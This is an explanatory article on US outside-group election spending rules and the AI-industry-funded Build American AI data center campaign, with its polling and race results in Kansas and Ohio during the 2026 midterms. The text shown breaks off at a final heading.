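# AI billionaires' and America PAC's ad campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections

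## How outside groups pay for election ads in the United States

Two advertising campaigns with ties to the technology industry drew attention before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to AI investors and to OpenAI's president, promoted data centers (the large computer facilities that run AI) in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. America PAC, Elon Musk's political committee, spent millions of dollars on US Senate races, most prominently against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. Americans call both organizations outside groups because neither is a party or a candidate's own campaign. The two follow quite different rules. America PAC's spending against a candidate is usually public within a day or two, but an ad praising a data center may not appear in federal election records at all.

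The Federal Election Commission (FEC) receives and publishes reports of spending on elections for president, Senate and House. What a group reports to the FEC depends on its legal form and the wording of its ads.

### Super PACs and the two rulings of 2010

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its ads with them. Super PACs resulted from two court rulings about nine weeks apart, rather than from a law designed by Congress.

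Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand just before the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for that kind of broadcast so close to an election. On 21 January 2010, the Supreme Court issued a ruling that reached well beyond the film, ending the ban on independent expenditures by corporations. An independent expenditure is spending on a message that openly supports or opposes a candidate, made without coordinating with any campaign. According to the FEC's summary, the majority reasoned that preventing corruption can justify limits on contributions to candidates, because a contribution may buy a favor, but that independent spending neither corrupts nor appears to corrupt. The Court left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and the rules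 requiring sponsors to report their spending and put their names on their ads. According to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*, five of the nine justices joined the part on spending and eight joined the part on disclosure.

SpeechNow.org, a group that wanted to pool individuals' money for independent expenditures, was meanwhile fighting a $5,000 cap on contributions to political committees. A district court had refused to suspend the cap, citing groups in the 2004 election that were independent in name but kept close ties to the parties and spent millions. On 26 March 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the cap as it applied to SpeechNow. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that does nothing else. According to the FEC's account of the case, they considered the question already settled by Citizens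 United. The court upheld the requirements to register and report.

A super PAC may take any amount from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. A super PAC may explicitly tell people to vote for or against someone, but it must report its finances, including the name, address, occupation and employer of each individual who gives more than $200. *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief (Vandewalker, 2026), describes this requirement and gives the limit on an individual's contribution to a candidate as $3,500. A donor who wants to spend a million dollars supporting a Senate candidate must therefore spend nearly all of it outside the candidate's campaign.

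The ban on coordination between outside groups and candidates is the weak point in these rules. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* describes illegal coordination as common on both sides and reports that the FEC has never fined a super PAC for working with a candidate. The center campaigns for stricter rules, but its claim about fines is fairly easy to check. On 30 June 2026, in a case that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee brought, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expected the ruling to make parties more attractive to donors, but they also expected super PACs and nonprofits to remain popular.

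### Nonprofits and 527 organizations

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit, named after its paragraph in the tax code. It can accept unlimited contributions from people and companies, and it can lobby without limit if the lobbying furthers its social welfare purpose. It can also run ads for and against candidates, but campaign work cannot be its primary activity.

No fixed percentage defines "primary." Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs the facts of each case, including staff time and the use of buildings as well as money. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, which drew a record number of public comments, but it never finalized the rules. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new rules.

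Some donors choose to give through a nonprofit for privacy. The nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, is public and lists the amounts of large gifts, generally those of $5,000 or more, but since 2020 it has not had to name the donors. The nonprofit keeps the names on file in case the IRS asks. Political spending whose original donors are not publicly disclosed is called dark money, and Vandewalker puts it at $1.9 billion in the 2024 election cycle, nearly double the previous record.

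This privacy has one exception, which matters for ads about candidates. *DC Court of Appeals Affirms District Court Decision* (Altman and Kahl, 2021) explains that a nonprofit that spends more than $250 on independent expenditures must name the people who gave it more than $200 in "contributions". According to the FEC summary of the case, that term covers only gifts that the donor intended to influence elections, not money for a group's general work. A client memo by TRSG (2020) added that the duty appeared to apply only to gifts made in the same quarter as the spending. On that reading, a donor who gives in September for an ad in October stays anonymous.

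Section 527 of the tax code covers organizations that exist to influence who wins public office. Super PACs are one kind of 527, and SpeechNow was a 527 too, but the term usually refers to groups that do not register with the FEC because they work on state races or avoid telling people how to vote in federal ones. These groups may accept contributions of any size, but a 2000 law, which the IRS (2000) described in a notice that October, made most of them disclose their contributors and spending. A donor who wants anonymity will therefore choose a 501(c)(4) instead. PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §527* lists the disclosure thresholds as $200 a year for a contributor and $500 for a payment, and the IRS runs a searchable database of the filings.

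### Ads about candidates and ads about issues

"Vote against Senator Smith" is an independent expenditure if a group pays for it without talking to Smith's opponent. "Data centers bring jobs to Ohio" is an issue ad: it argues for a policy and does not tell anyone how to vote. A nonprofit reports the ad about Smith to the FEC. It has no reason to report the one about jobs, even if it spends millions on it in a state with a close Senate race. (A super PAC would have to include the cost in its regular reports, since it accounts for all its money, but not among its independent expenditures.)

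An ad that attacks Senator Smith for her record but never mentions voting falls between the two. In 2002 Congress required disclosure of some of these ads, which it called electioneering communications. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines them as ads that run on broadcast, cable or satellite, refer to a clearly identified federal candidate, and air within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. At least 50,000 people in the candidate's state or district must be able to receive them. The 60-day period for the 2026 general election began on 4 September. A nonprofit that spent more than $10,000 on such ads in the year had to report them within 24 hours on a separate form (Form 9) and name donors who gave for the purpose of supporting them.

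In *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election*, an alert published on 3 September 2026, the law firm Wiley warned companies and trade associations that only an ad's language, not its intent, determines whether it must be reported to the FEC. Even the words "your Congresswoman" might be enough. The warning was meant for groups that think they are lobbying. For example, a television ad asking viewers to tell their congresswoman to back a new data center could have to be reported if she was on the ballot, but not if the ad left out any reference to her.

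A group can also avoid reporting an ad's cost by running it online. The 2002 law that requires this reporting covers the mass media of its day, and Congress has not extended it to YouTube, Facebook or streaming services. According to Vandewalker, federal rules require spending reports for only three kinds of online political ads: those from committees registered with the FEC, those that expressly say how to vote, and those that ask for a campaign contribution. A nonprofit can therefore run an online ad attacking Senator Smith a week before the election without reporting its cost, as long as the ad doesn't expressly say how to vote or ask for a contribution. Data voluntarily published by Meta, Google, Snap and X show $1.9 billion in online political spending in the 2024 cycle, excluding payments to influencers. Some states and cities apply their own rules to internet ads, but only for state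 and local elections.

### The fast reports and Schedule E

Regular reports would often reach voters too late, so groups that make independent expenditures must also send the FEC quick notices of that spending. One of two spending thresholds triggers a notice, depending on how close the election is.

| | 48-hour report | 24-hour report |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that triggers it | $10,000 or more | $1,000 or more |
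| Period for the 2026 general election | up to 14 October | 15 October to 1 November |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the ad reaches the public | 24 hours after the ad reaches the public |

The dates come from the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. Groups did not have to file a 24- or 48-hour report for spending that first reached the public on 2 or 3 November, so voters could learn of it only after the election.

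A group adds up its spending separately for each race to determine whether it has reached the reporting threshold. According to the FEC, an ad for one candidate and an ad against her opponent count toward the same total, but Senate and House races are counted separately, as are primaries and general elections. The total includes signed contracts as well as payments. The group must file another report for each further $10,000 it spends, or each further $1,000 in the last weeks before the election. Nonprofits follow the same timetable but file on Form 5.

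Political committees use Schedule E, which they file a second time with their next regular report. (Anyone adding up the totals has to take care not to count the money twice.) The FEC's *48-hour reports* describes what goes into each entry:

- the payee's name and address, once payments to it pass $200
- the date the ad reached the public, and the date of payment if known
- the amount
- the purpose, for example a television ad
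- the candidate, with the office, state and district, and the election concerned
- whether the spending supports or opposes that candidate
- the running total for that race in the calendar year

When a committee reports a payment to the FEC, it marks the payment as supporting or opposing a candidate. In the FEC's example, an imaginary committee reports one payment supporting Martha Washington and another opposing Frances Jones in the same Virginia primary. Both payments help Washington, but the marks show that only the second is an attack. A group's attack share is the sum of its "oppose" entries divided by the sum of all its entries.

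The committee also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent. Schedule E has no field for donors. The committee names them in its regular reports, which it files on a slower schedule.

### One million dollars by four routes

A hypothetical investor gives $1 million on 16 October 2026, and the ads air on television on 20 October. In three versions of this example, the ad urges Texans to vote against a Senate candidate. In the fourth, it praises data centers and doesn't name anyone.

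| Route | What the public can see of the ad money | When the investor's name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a super PAC | A 24-hour report by 21 October, with the amount, the payee, the candidate and the mark "oppose" | 3 December 2026 |
| Gift to a nonprofit, which buys the ad | A 24-hour report by 21 October | By the end of January 2027 if the gift was meant to influence elections; otherwise never |
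| Gift to a nonprofit, which passes it to a super PAC | A 24-hour report by 21 October, from the super PAC | Normally never; the nonprofit appears as the donor on 3 December |
| Gift to a nonprofit, which buys the data center ad | Nothing at the FEC | Never |

The super PAC is the most open of these routes, but even there voters may not learn who paid until a month after they vote. According to the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*, the last full report before the election was due on 22 October and covered money only up to 14 October. If the investor had paid on 5 October, a super PAC active in the race would have had to name her twelve days before the vote. Donors and their lawyers can use these dates to time payments so that they are disclosed only after the election.

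People have long complained about donors passing money through nonprofits first, and supporters of both parties have reason to. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money 'security blanket'* describes donors using 501(c)(4) nonprofits as intermediaries. Super PACs have to list their donors, but when money comes through a nonprofit, they can list the nonprofit as the donor.

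The first official trace of the data center ad will be the nonprofit's Form 990 for 2026, which is due in May 2027, or as late as November with the usual extension. It will show a $1 million gift without the donor's name. Until then, the public has only the ad and perhaps an entry in a platform's archive, if the group also ran it online.

### What was at stake in 2026

All 435 House seats and about a third of Senate seats were up for election on 3 November 2026, deciding control of Congress for the last two years of Donald Trump's presidency. Republicans had won both chambers in 2024. A month before the vote, PBS News' *Who's spending big, and where, in most expensive election cycle ever* (2026) reported that billions of dollars were going into the contest. By 19 October, ad spending had passed $10 billion, a record. Greene (2026), in *Midterm Ad Spending Has Surpassed $10B. Where Is the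 Money Coming From?*, attributed the surge to super PACs and billionaires, with hundreds of millions of dollars going into the competitive Senate races.

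## Build American AI's data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin

Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, announced its data center campaign on 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the election. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions of dollars, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The spending would cover paid advertising, research, public education, grassroots engagement (getting members of the public to speak up) and earned media (news coverage the group doesn't pay for).

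The group argued that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for their 2027 sessions, when the governors and legislators elected in November would decide on tax breaks, electricity rules and construction bans.

The AI industry had data center projects to protect in these states. Moore (2026) noted in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that companies had many data centers planned in Kansas. Amazon, Google and Meta had projects in Ohio. OpenAI was planning a very large one there and a $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Data centers had also become an issue in a statewide race in each state.

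On the day of the announcement, President Trump wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", which frustrated and confused some of his followers, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Axios contrasted his post with the industry's more disciplined effort to win over skeptics. That effort was fairly new. In Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), published eleven days earlier, a Republican operative complained that data center companies did not know how to fight and were used to "fluffy ads".

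### Who runs the group and who pays for it

Build American AI, a nonprofit, started in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC would put tens of millions of dollars into midterm races, while the nonprofit would run issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda, above all for federal rather than state regulation of AI. When Trump signed an executive order that December calling for a federal framework to override state AI laws, Build American AI applauded it.

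Build American AI's executive director is Nathan Leamer. According to Moore, he was a vice president at Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm, and a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. He is also a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy nonprofit that a watchdog group has traced to the conservative Koch political network. A construction trade group paid his consulting firm more than $150,000 in 2024, before Build American AI existed. Builders profit from data centers, but Moore does not connect the payment to Build American AI's work. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes the organization's leaders as one Republican operative and one person from Democratic circles.

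News reports usually name four people as Build American AI's financial backers: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI; OpenAI president Greg Brockman; and his wife, Anna Brockman. All four are documented donors to Leading the Future, but it is not public whether any of them also gave directly to Build American AI.

According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, FEC data indicated that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. By then, the super PAC had raised at least $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans and the AI company Perplexity, so some of their money probably reached the nonprofit this way. But $500,000 is only one percent of the cash the nonprofit had in August 2026.

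The rest could have come from later transfers, which Leading the Future would have to report, but the super PAC probably did not have enough money to supply all of it. Ecarma puts its total fundraising since August 2025 at $75.1 million, and Moore counted more than $28 million that it had spent on candidates through its affiliates. That leaves about $47 million, slightly less than the nonprofit had in the bank. This estimate is rough because the filings lag and the affiliates may have raised some money themselves, but it suggests that people or companies gave directly to Build American AI, and the public has no way to check who they were.

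Reporters describe the funding with varying care. Moore writes that the group is "tied to" the four donors. Ecarma lists them as backers of the whole Leading the Future network, along with Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the data company Palantir. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, names Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman as backers of the nonprofit itself and adds that Leading the Future is reportedly paying for the ad campaign. The documented $500,000 is too small to establish that Leading the Future is paying for the campaign, though it may well be.

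### The ads and their wording

Build American AI advertised on Facebook and posted on X. Ecarma reviewed the group's X posts and its ads in Meta's public ad archive, and wrote on 9 September that it had focused its latest round of ads on Wisconsin, Kansas and Ohio.

Few of the paid ads he quotes are about data centers. Many asked people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a "comprehensive national AI plan", including investment in the power grid and chipmaking. An August ad included the line "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." The group had started with this agenda in 2025. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had earlier lobbied for a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which was in the House version of Trump's 2025 budget bill but failed in the Senate.

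The group tailored other ads to different audiences. Some showed American flags with the claim that "America must lead the AI race". Others showed stock photos of young Black professionals, denounced Wall Street elitism and promised "a more inclusive economy".

The group defended data centers most bluntly in its social media posts. One began, "Data centers are not evil," and described them as providers of jobs and services. Another praised the people who build them and insisted that their jobs "are not temporary". Ecarma disputes this, citing research from the Brookings Institution and others that most of the direct jobs are temporary construction work. Even a large data center typically needs fewer than 200 permanent employees. The claim is easier to defend for the building trades as a whole, since an electrician can move from site to site while the boom lasts, but a town that accepts a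 single data center has the construction jobs only until the work there ends.

The group also blamed foreign adversaries for some of the opposition, writing that "China-aligned networks" had helped fuel campaigns that stalled $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure in 14 states. Ecarma calls the report behind this claim dubious, because it attributed the delays to protests by a fringe left-wing organization in California. Other pro-AI groups had taken similar claims to Congress in the spring. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), critics of one large project insisted that their protests were organic, and people in the AI world acknowledged that China was not the only source of the hostility. In a Gallup survey that May, 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities. A group with foreign ties may have joined or amplified some protests,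 but a fringe organization seems unlikely to have persuaded so many people.

### Making companies pay their own way

Much of the public's anger was about electricity bills. A large data center can require new power plants and transmission lines, and if a utility recovers the cost through its general rates, households pay part of it. Build American AI said companies should pay for what they consume. The group expected voters to view construction more favorably if the industry also generated local tax revenue and gave communities a choice.

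It pointed to Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models, though the three have rather different policies:

- In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, was requiring companies to pay their own infrastructure costs. The group said that this struck the right balance. Abbott had also spoken harshly of data centers in the preceding weeks and paused new grid approvals until the state completed an audit, so he was an awkward example for a campaign in favor of building more of them.
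- In Colorado, the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, was openly enthusiastic about data centers.
- Georgia offered them tax exemptions.

The Georgia example fits poorly with the rest of the message, because a state that exempts data centers from taxes gives up some of the revenue that the group counted among their benefits. Giving communities a choice is also risky for the industry because, judging by the Gallup figures, many would refuse data centers.

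Earlier in 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed Trump's ratepayer-protection pledge, under which companies cover the power generation and grid upgrades that their projects require. Similar state laws would cost these seven companies little beyond what they had already promised, and would extend the obligation to developers that had not signed. Such laws also gave Build American AI a way to address complaints about electricity bills without a moratorium on all new construction.

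### The announced budget and the traceable money

The $50 million was the cash that the group said it had for all its activities, not an advertising budget for the three states, though news coverage often put the figure next to their names. The group meant to continue the campaign into 2027. Wilkins, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the ad campaign would cost "millions of dollars" and that the group had not disclosed an exact figure. The announcement, as Curi reported it, did not break down the money by state.

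Build American AI had more cash than campaigns and outside groups together had spent that year on election ads that mentioned data centers. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) carried an NPR analysis of data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, which put that spending at just over $45 million from January to early September.

*Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race* (Gibbs, 2026) gives more precise figures for Building the Future, a super PAC that the nonprofit launched alongside the campaign.

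| Amount | What the money was | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $50 million | Build American AI's cash in August 2026, by its own account | Curi |
| "Millions of dollars" | The planned cost of its ad campaign | Wilkins, citing Bloomberg |
| $500,000 | Leading the Future's payments to Build American AI by the end of 2025 | Transformer, from FEC data |
| More than $500,000 | Build American AI's spending, earlier in 2026, to acquire a list of followers | Moore, citing Transformer |
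| $1.5 million | Building the Future's spending for Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor of Kansas | Gibbs |
| About $1.5 million | Building the Future's advertising for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican | Gibbs |

The money for Masterson is the only spending here that reporters tied to one of the three states, and it came from the super PAC. The nonprofit's own ad spending in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin is much harder to establish because FEC records do not cover its issue ads, and its 2026 tax return will list its total advertising spending but not break it down by state.

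Other organizations were running similar ads, which complicates any estimate based on what voters saw. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, has set up local advocacy groups since 2024 under the name America Connects. Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, found nearly identical videos from several of them, including Connected Ohio. Moore counted eight states with such groups and nearly 54 million YouTube views for the ads in five of them. A cheerful video about data centers that an Ohioan saw in the summer of 2026 may well have come from the trade association, whose spending does not belong in Build American AI's total.

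### Building the Future and the money in Kansas

Build American AI created Building the Future to support state and federal candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not. At the launch, the group told Curi that it was focusing on issues for now rather than specific races.

The super PAC was active in races within two months. *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (Political Wire, 2026) excerpts a 26 October *New York Times* report that the data center industry was beginning to spend on elections for the first time and that its first goal was to elect Graham. South Carolina was not one of the three states in the August announcement, but Graham's race there was unexpectedly tight, and a late advertising campaign had some chance of making a difference.

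Two days later, O'Shea Becker (2026) of the Kansas City television station KSHB reported in *National political action committees pour money into Kansas data center politics* that pro-data center committees were sending both funds and messaging into the state. These October reports concern political committees, while the accounts of the nonprofit's own ads in the three states date mainly from late August and early September. Those accounts are therefore weaker evidence of what the nonprofit was running in the last weeks before the vote.

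Masterson suited the super PAC Building the Future well because, according to Gibbs, it had promised to back candidates whose policies would protect communities, preserve water and prevent increases in electricity bills. Masterson opposed a statewide moratorium, while his Democratic opponent, Cindy Holscher, wanted to pause new projects. He proposed two legal safeguards based on the principle that companies should pay. Developers would have to sign long-term power purchase agreements, which commit them to buying electricity for years, so that other customers are less likely to have to pay for a power plant built for a data center that closes. Developers would also pay large-load tariffs, which are special rates for very big users. Masterson lost narrowly, and Graham lost too. Gibbs names no candidate in Ohio or Wisconsin whom the super PAC supported.

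The industry had influence in Kansas well before the super PAC arrived. Hays Post's *Debate about Kansas law incentivizing data center construction charges up governor’s race* (2026), a reprint of a Kansas Reflector article, describes how lobbyists for AI and information technology championed a 2025 law that exempts large data centers from state and local sales tax for 20 years. Legislators of both parties voted for it, including Masterson and Holscher. By 11 October 2026 the two were criticizing each other over the law and campaign donations. Holscher called Masterson a "stooge for big tech" that month, so open support from a pro-data center group carried some risk for him. It could pay for ads, but it also gave Holscher an example to cite.

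Building the Future's spending for Graham should appear on Schedule E, but its spending for Masterson falls under state rules because he was running for governor. If Build American AI supplied the money, the super PAC's donor list would show only the nonprofit's name.

### Dark money and paid-for grassroots support

Moore and Ecarma both call Build American AI a dark money group, which is accurate but does not imply that the group broke any law. The secrecy is only partial, because the largest known donors to the wider network appear by name in Leading the Future's filings. But the nonprofit's cash equaled about two thirds of everything the super PAC had raised in a year, so a large share of the network's money was held by a group that does not have to identify its donors.

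Transformer, a publication about AI policy, separately accused the group of building a mailing list mostly through paid ads and then presenting it as evidence of grassroots activism. Moore summarizes the finding as more than half a million dollars spent on "acquiring a list of followers", which could be misread as saying that the group bought the names. The ads asking people to sign a letter to Congress may have helped build the list, since petitions normally collect signers' contact details.

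People who join in this way may sincerely support data centers. But the length of the list depends heavily on how much the group spends on ads, so the list is poor evidence of how many people would have organized on their own. Transformer acknowledged that such tactics are common in American politics, citing Public First Action, a group on the other side of the AI debate. That group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, an AI company then worth $380 billion.

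Representatives of Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign. In a statement to Bloomberg about the data center ads, Build American AI said the stakes were too high to let the "loudest and most extreme voices" decide the country's future. It argued that driving away responsible investment would deprive Americans of good jobs and weaken their communities. Build American AI was responding to opponents of data centers, who by then were a majority in national polls. It did not address the complaints about undisclosed donors or the mailing list.

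## Data centers in the Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin elections

A year before the midterms, Americans were almost evenly split on data centers. In a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, an energy news outlet, 44% supported building them and 42% were opposed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes how quickly opinion turned against them. Many people came to blame data centers for high electricity bills. Others worried that AI would take their jobs, and data centers were the one part of the industry they could do something about, because they need local permits. By August 2026, when Build American AI announced its campaign, both parties were running ads against data centers.

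### What pollsters asked

The most detailed poll from any of the three states is Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly interviewed 1,015 registered Ohio voters between 28 May and 1 June 2026, asking whether they would favor or oppose "building a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence technology." 65% were opposed and 32% in favor, with a margin of error of three points. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 41% of voters strongly opposed and 9% strongly in favor.

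National polls that asked about people's own areas had similar results. Gallup found that 71% opposed data centers in their area. (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates that poll to March, while other outlets date it to May.) Fewer people objected to a nuclear plant nearby, according to The Daily Beast's *GOP Panics Over New Threat That Could Sink MAGA Senator*. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition grew from 49% to 61% within months in two polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

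| Poll | Date | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | September 2025 | Americans | Building data centers | 44% support, 42% oppose |
| Annenberg | February and March 2026 | Americans | New data centers in their area | 49% oppose |
| Gallup | March 2026 | Americans | An AI data center in their area | 71% oppose |
| Fox News | 28 May to 1 June 2026 | 1,015 registered Ohio voters | A data center "in your area" | 65% oppose, 32% favor |
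| Reuters/Ipsos | June 2026 | Americans | Whether it is good to build data centers "at a rapid rate" | 64% say it is not |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June 2026 | Americans | Living close to one | 14% willing |
| Annenberg | Summer 2026 | Americans | New data centers in their area | 61% oppose |

The Reuters/Ipsos survey asked the same people about the national building boom and about living near a data center. Up to 36% may have approved of the boom, though that figure probably includes some people with no opinion, but only 14% were willing to live close to a data center. A good number of people therefore seem to have wanted data centers built somewhere else. The national question was about the speed of construction, and a person who wants it slowed doesn't necessarily want it to stop.

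Most voters in a statewide race do not live near a proposed site, so the "in your area" figures overstate how many had a local project to oppose. But data centers can affect the electricity bills of people who live far from them, because a utility can spread its costs across all its customers. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity costs.

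### The case for building them

President Trump argued at a White House event that summer that any mayor or governor should want a data center. He called the jobs and tax payments "enormous" and warned that places that turned one down would be left behind, since plenty of others wanted one.

The construction unions agreed with him about the jobs. Signal Ohio, a nonprofit news outlet, described a crowded public hearing in Millersport, a village east of Columbus, where leaders of the electricians, operating engineers, plumbers and carpenters argued that data centers meant good work for their members. Residents groaned because the union leaders had all come from Columbus and would not have to breathe the fumes from the gas-fired power plants under discussion. Technology companies increasingly build such plants so that their data centers won't raise other people's electricity bills, but the plants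 give neighbors a new complaint about their health.

The tax argument for data centers is weaker in states that already give them tax breaks, such as Kansas, which has a sales tax exemption, and Ohio. A town may still benefit if the project would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Supporters also cited competition with China. A Republican operative told NPR anonymously that data centers were necessary to win that race and that the most popular position was to allow them as long as they paid for their own energy. The China argument is weakest at the local level, because the United States can lead in AI whether or not Millersport has a data center. A town can therefore accept the argument and still vote no. If enough towns do so, developers will have nowhere to build. Brookings warned that a slowdown could hurt the wider economy, because much of the recent rise in share prices depended on a few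 technology companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

### Kansas

Kansas usually votes Republican, but its governor, Laura Kelly, was a Democrat who could not run again. *In Kansas, a data center backlash is uniting voters* (Gardenswartz, 2026) described complaints about the effects of data center projects on health, utility costs and farmland, and reported that even some Trump supporters were turning against the president over the projects.

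In the Democratic primary for governor of Kansas in August, Cindy Holscher, a state senator, beat Ethan Corson, who took a more centrist position on data center expansion. The Washington Examiner commentary *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* treats her victory as a clear message from voters about data centers. Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate, won the Republican primary despite attacks over data center tax incentives. His win is hard to reconcile with that interpretation unless Republican voters cared more about other issues.

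In the general election, Holscher promised to halt new data centers, while Masterson wanted to allow them with conditions. According to MPR News, even ads supporting Masterson linked data centers to rising energy costs, much as Democratic ads did elsewhere. His biggest promise was to cut property taxes.

Holscher won, but so narrowly that the Associated Press did not call the race until 12 November, nine days after the election. Officials spent those days counting mail-in and provisional ballots, according to *Cindy Holscher continues Kansas Democrats’ winning streak by cinching race for governor* (Boblitt, 2026). *It's official* (Hanna, 2026) reported that she won despite heavy Republican spending, including the $1.5 million from Building the Future. Her win also broke a 60-year pattern in which the other party won the office whenever a Kansas governor retired or reached the term limit.

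Adam Hamilton, the pastor of the country's largest United Methodist church, unseated Republican US Senator Roger Marshall and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Kansas since 1932. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that ad spending on the race rose from $12 million in the two weeks to 11 October to $34 million in the next two, with about 58% of it favoring Hamilton. A Democrat also unseated the state's attorney general, Kris Kobach, best known for strict voter ID laws. Hanna writes that the same political conditions helped Holscher and Hamilton, and in a year like that a Democrat could probably have won the governor's race without promising to stop data centers. But the margin was so small that almost anything could have decided the race, including Holscher's promise.

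### Ohio

Ohio had the biggest projects and the most organized resistance. In August, OpenAI confirmed that it was behind a data center in Piketon, in southern Ohio, that it called the largest in America. One of the country's largest gas-fired power plants would supply its electricity. Google was building a $500 million data center in Lima that had infuriated residents. In Ashville, south of Columbus, opponents of another project had gone to the Ohio Supreme Court to try to force a public vote on it.

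By election day, Ohio had 125 local moratoriums on data centers, and 21 more local measures were on the ballot (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The opposition was not especially partisan. Signal Ohio found an environmental advocate, an "election integrity" campaigner and an anti-vaccine lobbyist all looking forward to the same hearing.

In Ohio's US Senate race, Republican Jon Husted was defending his seat against Democrat Sherrod Brown, who lost his own Senate seat in 2024. As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported tax breaks for data centers and encouraged towns to build them. Brown hesitated to attack him for it because construction unions like data centers, but changed his mind in July. *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported the release of two ads on 20 July. By late August, Brown had spent millions on a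 campaign calling Husted "the face of data centers", according to Axios.

In July, Husted backed legislation to make data centers pay for their own electricity. The Daily Signal's *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio’s Elections?* reports that Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, brought up Brown's support for data centers in 2015. Brown had backed a project near Columbus that year, when the state's tax break cost much less. His campaign answered that Ohioans should decide for themselves whether their communities get data centers, which let him oppose Husted without opposing every construction job.

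### The leaked Republican memo

On 19 August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, sent AI companies a memo about Husted's race. Axios first reported the memo, and Signal Ohio then obtained a copy. The committee wrote that, more than anything else in the race, "data centers are the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It told the industry to fix its "toxic brand" quickly and warned that politicians could not do it alone. It also said that if Husted lost because of data centers, the industry would get the blame and other politicians would learn a lesson.

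Reporters treated the memo as a remarkable admission, and it was unusual for a party to write this about its own candidate. The memo was also, in effect, a request for money from technology companies, so the committee had a reason to tell them that their industry was the problem. Signal Ohio read it as a call for the companies to start paying, and Brown's campaign manager accused Husted of begging "corporate friends" to bail him out.

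The polls don't fit the memo's diagnosis well. In the Fox News poll that ended on 1 June, Brown already led Husted by 53% to 45%, seven weeks before Parks reported on his two data center ads. The committee described the race in August as a dead heat. Brown's ads cannot have created his June lead because they ran later, although the unpopularity of data centers may have contributed to it. Husted had other problems too. Half of Ohio voters had an unfavorable opinion of him, 57% had one of Trump, and 46% were extremely or very concerned that Husted was too close to the president.

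Build American AI announced its campaign in Ohio and the other two states twelve days after the memo. Given the timing, the group may have been responding to the same worries, but its ads were about the industry's reputation and included no appeal to vote for Husted.

Brown won the Ohio Senate race even though Republicans had more money than Democrats. The Wesleyan Media Project counted roughly $211 million in advertising in the race from 28 September to 25 October, and only about 40% of it favored him.

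### Ramaswamy's moratorium

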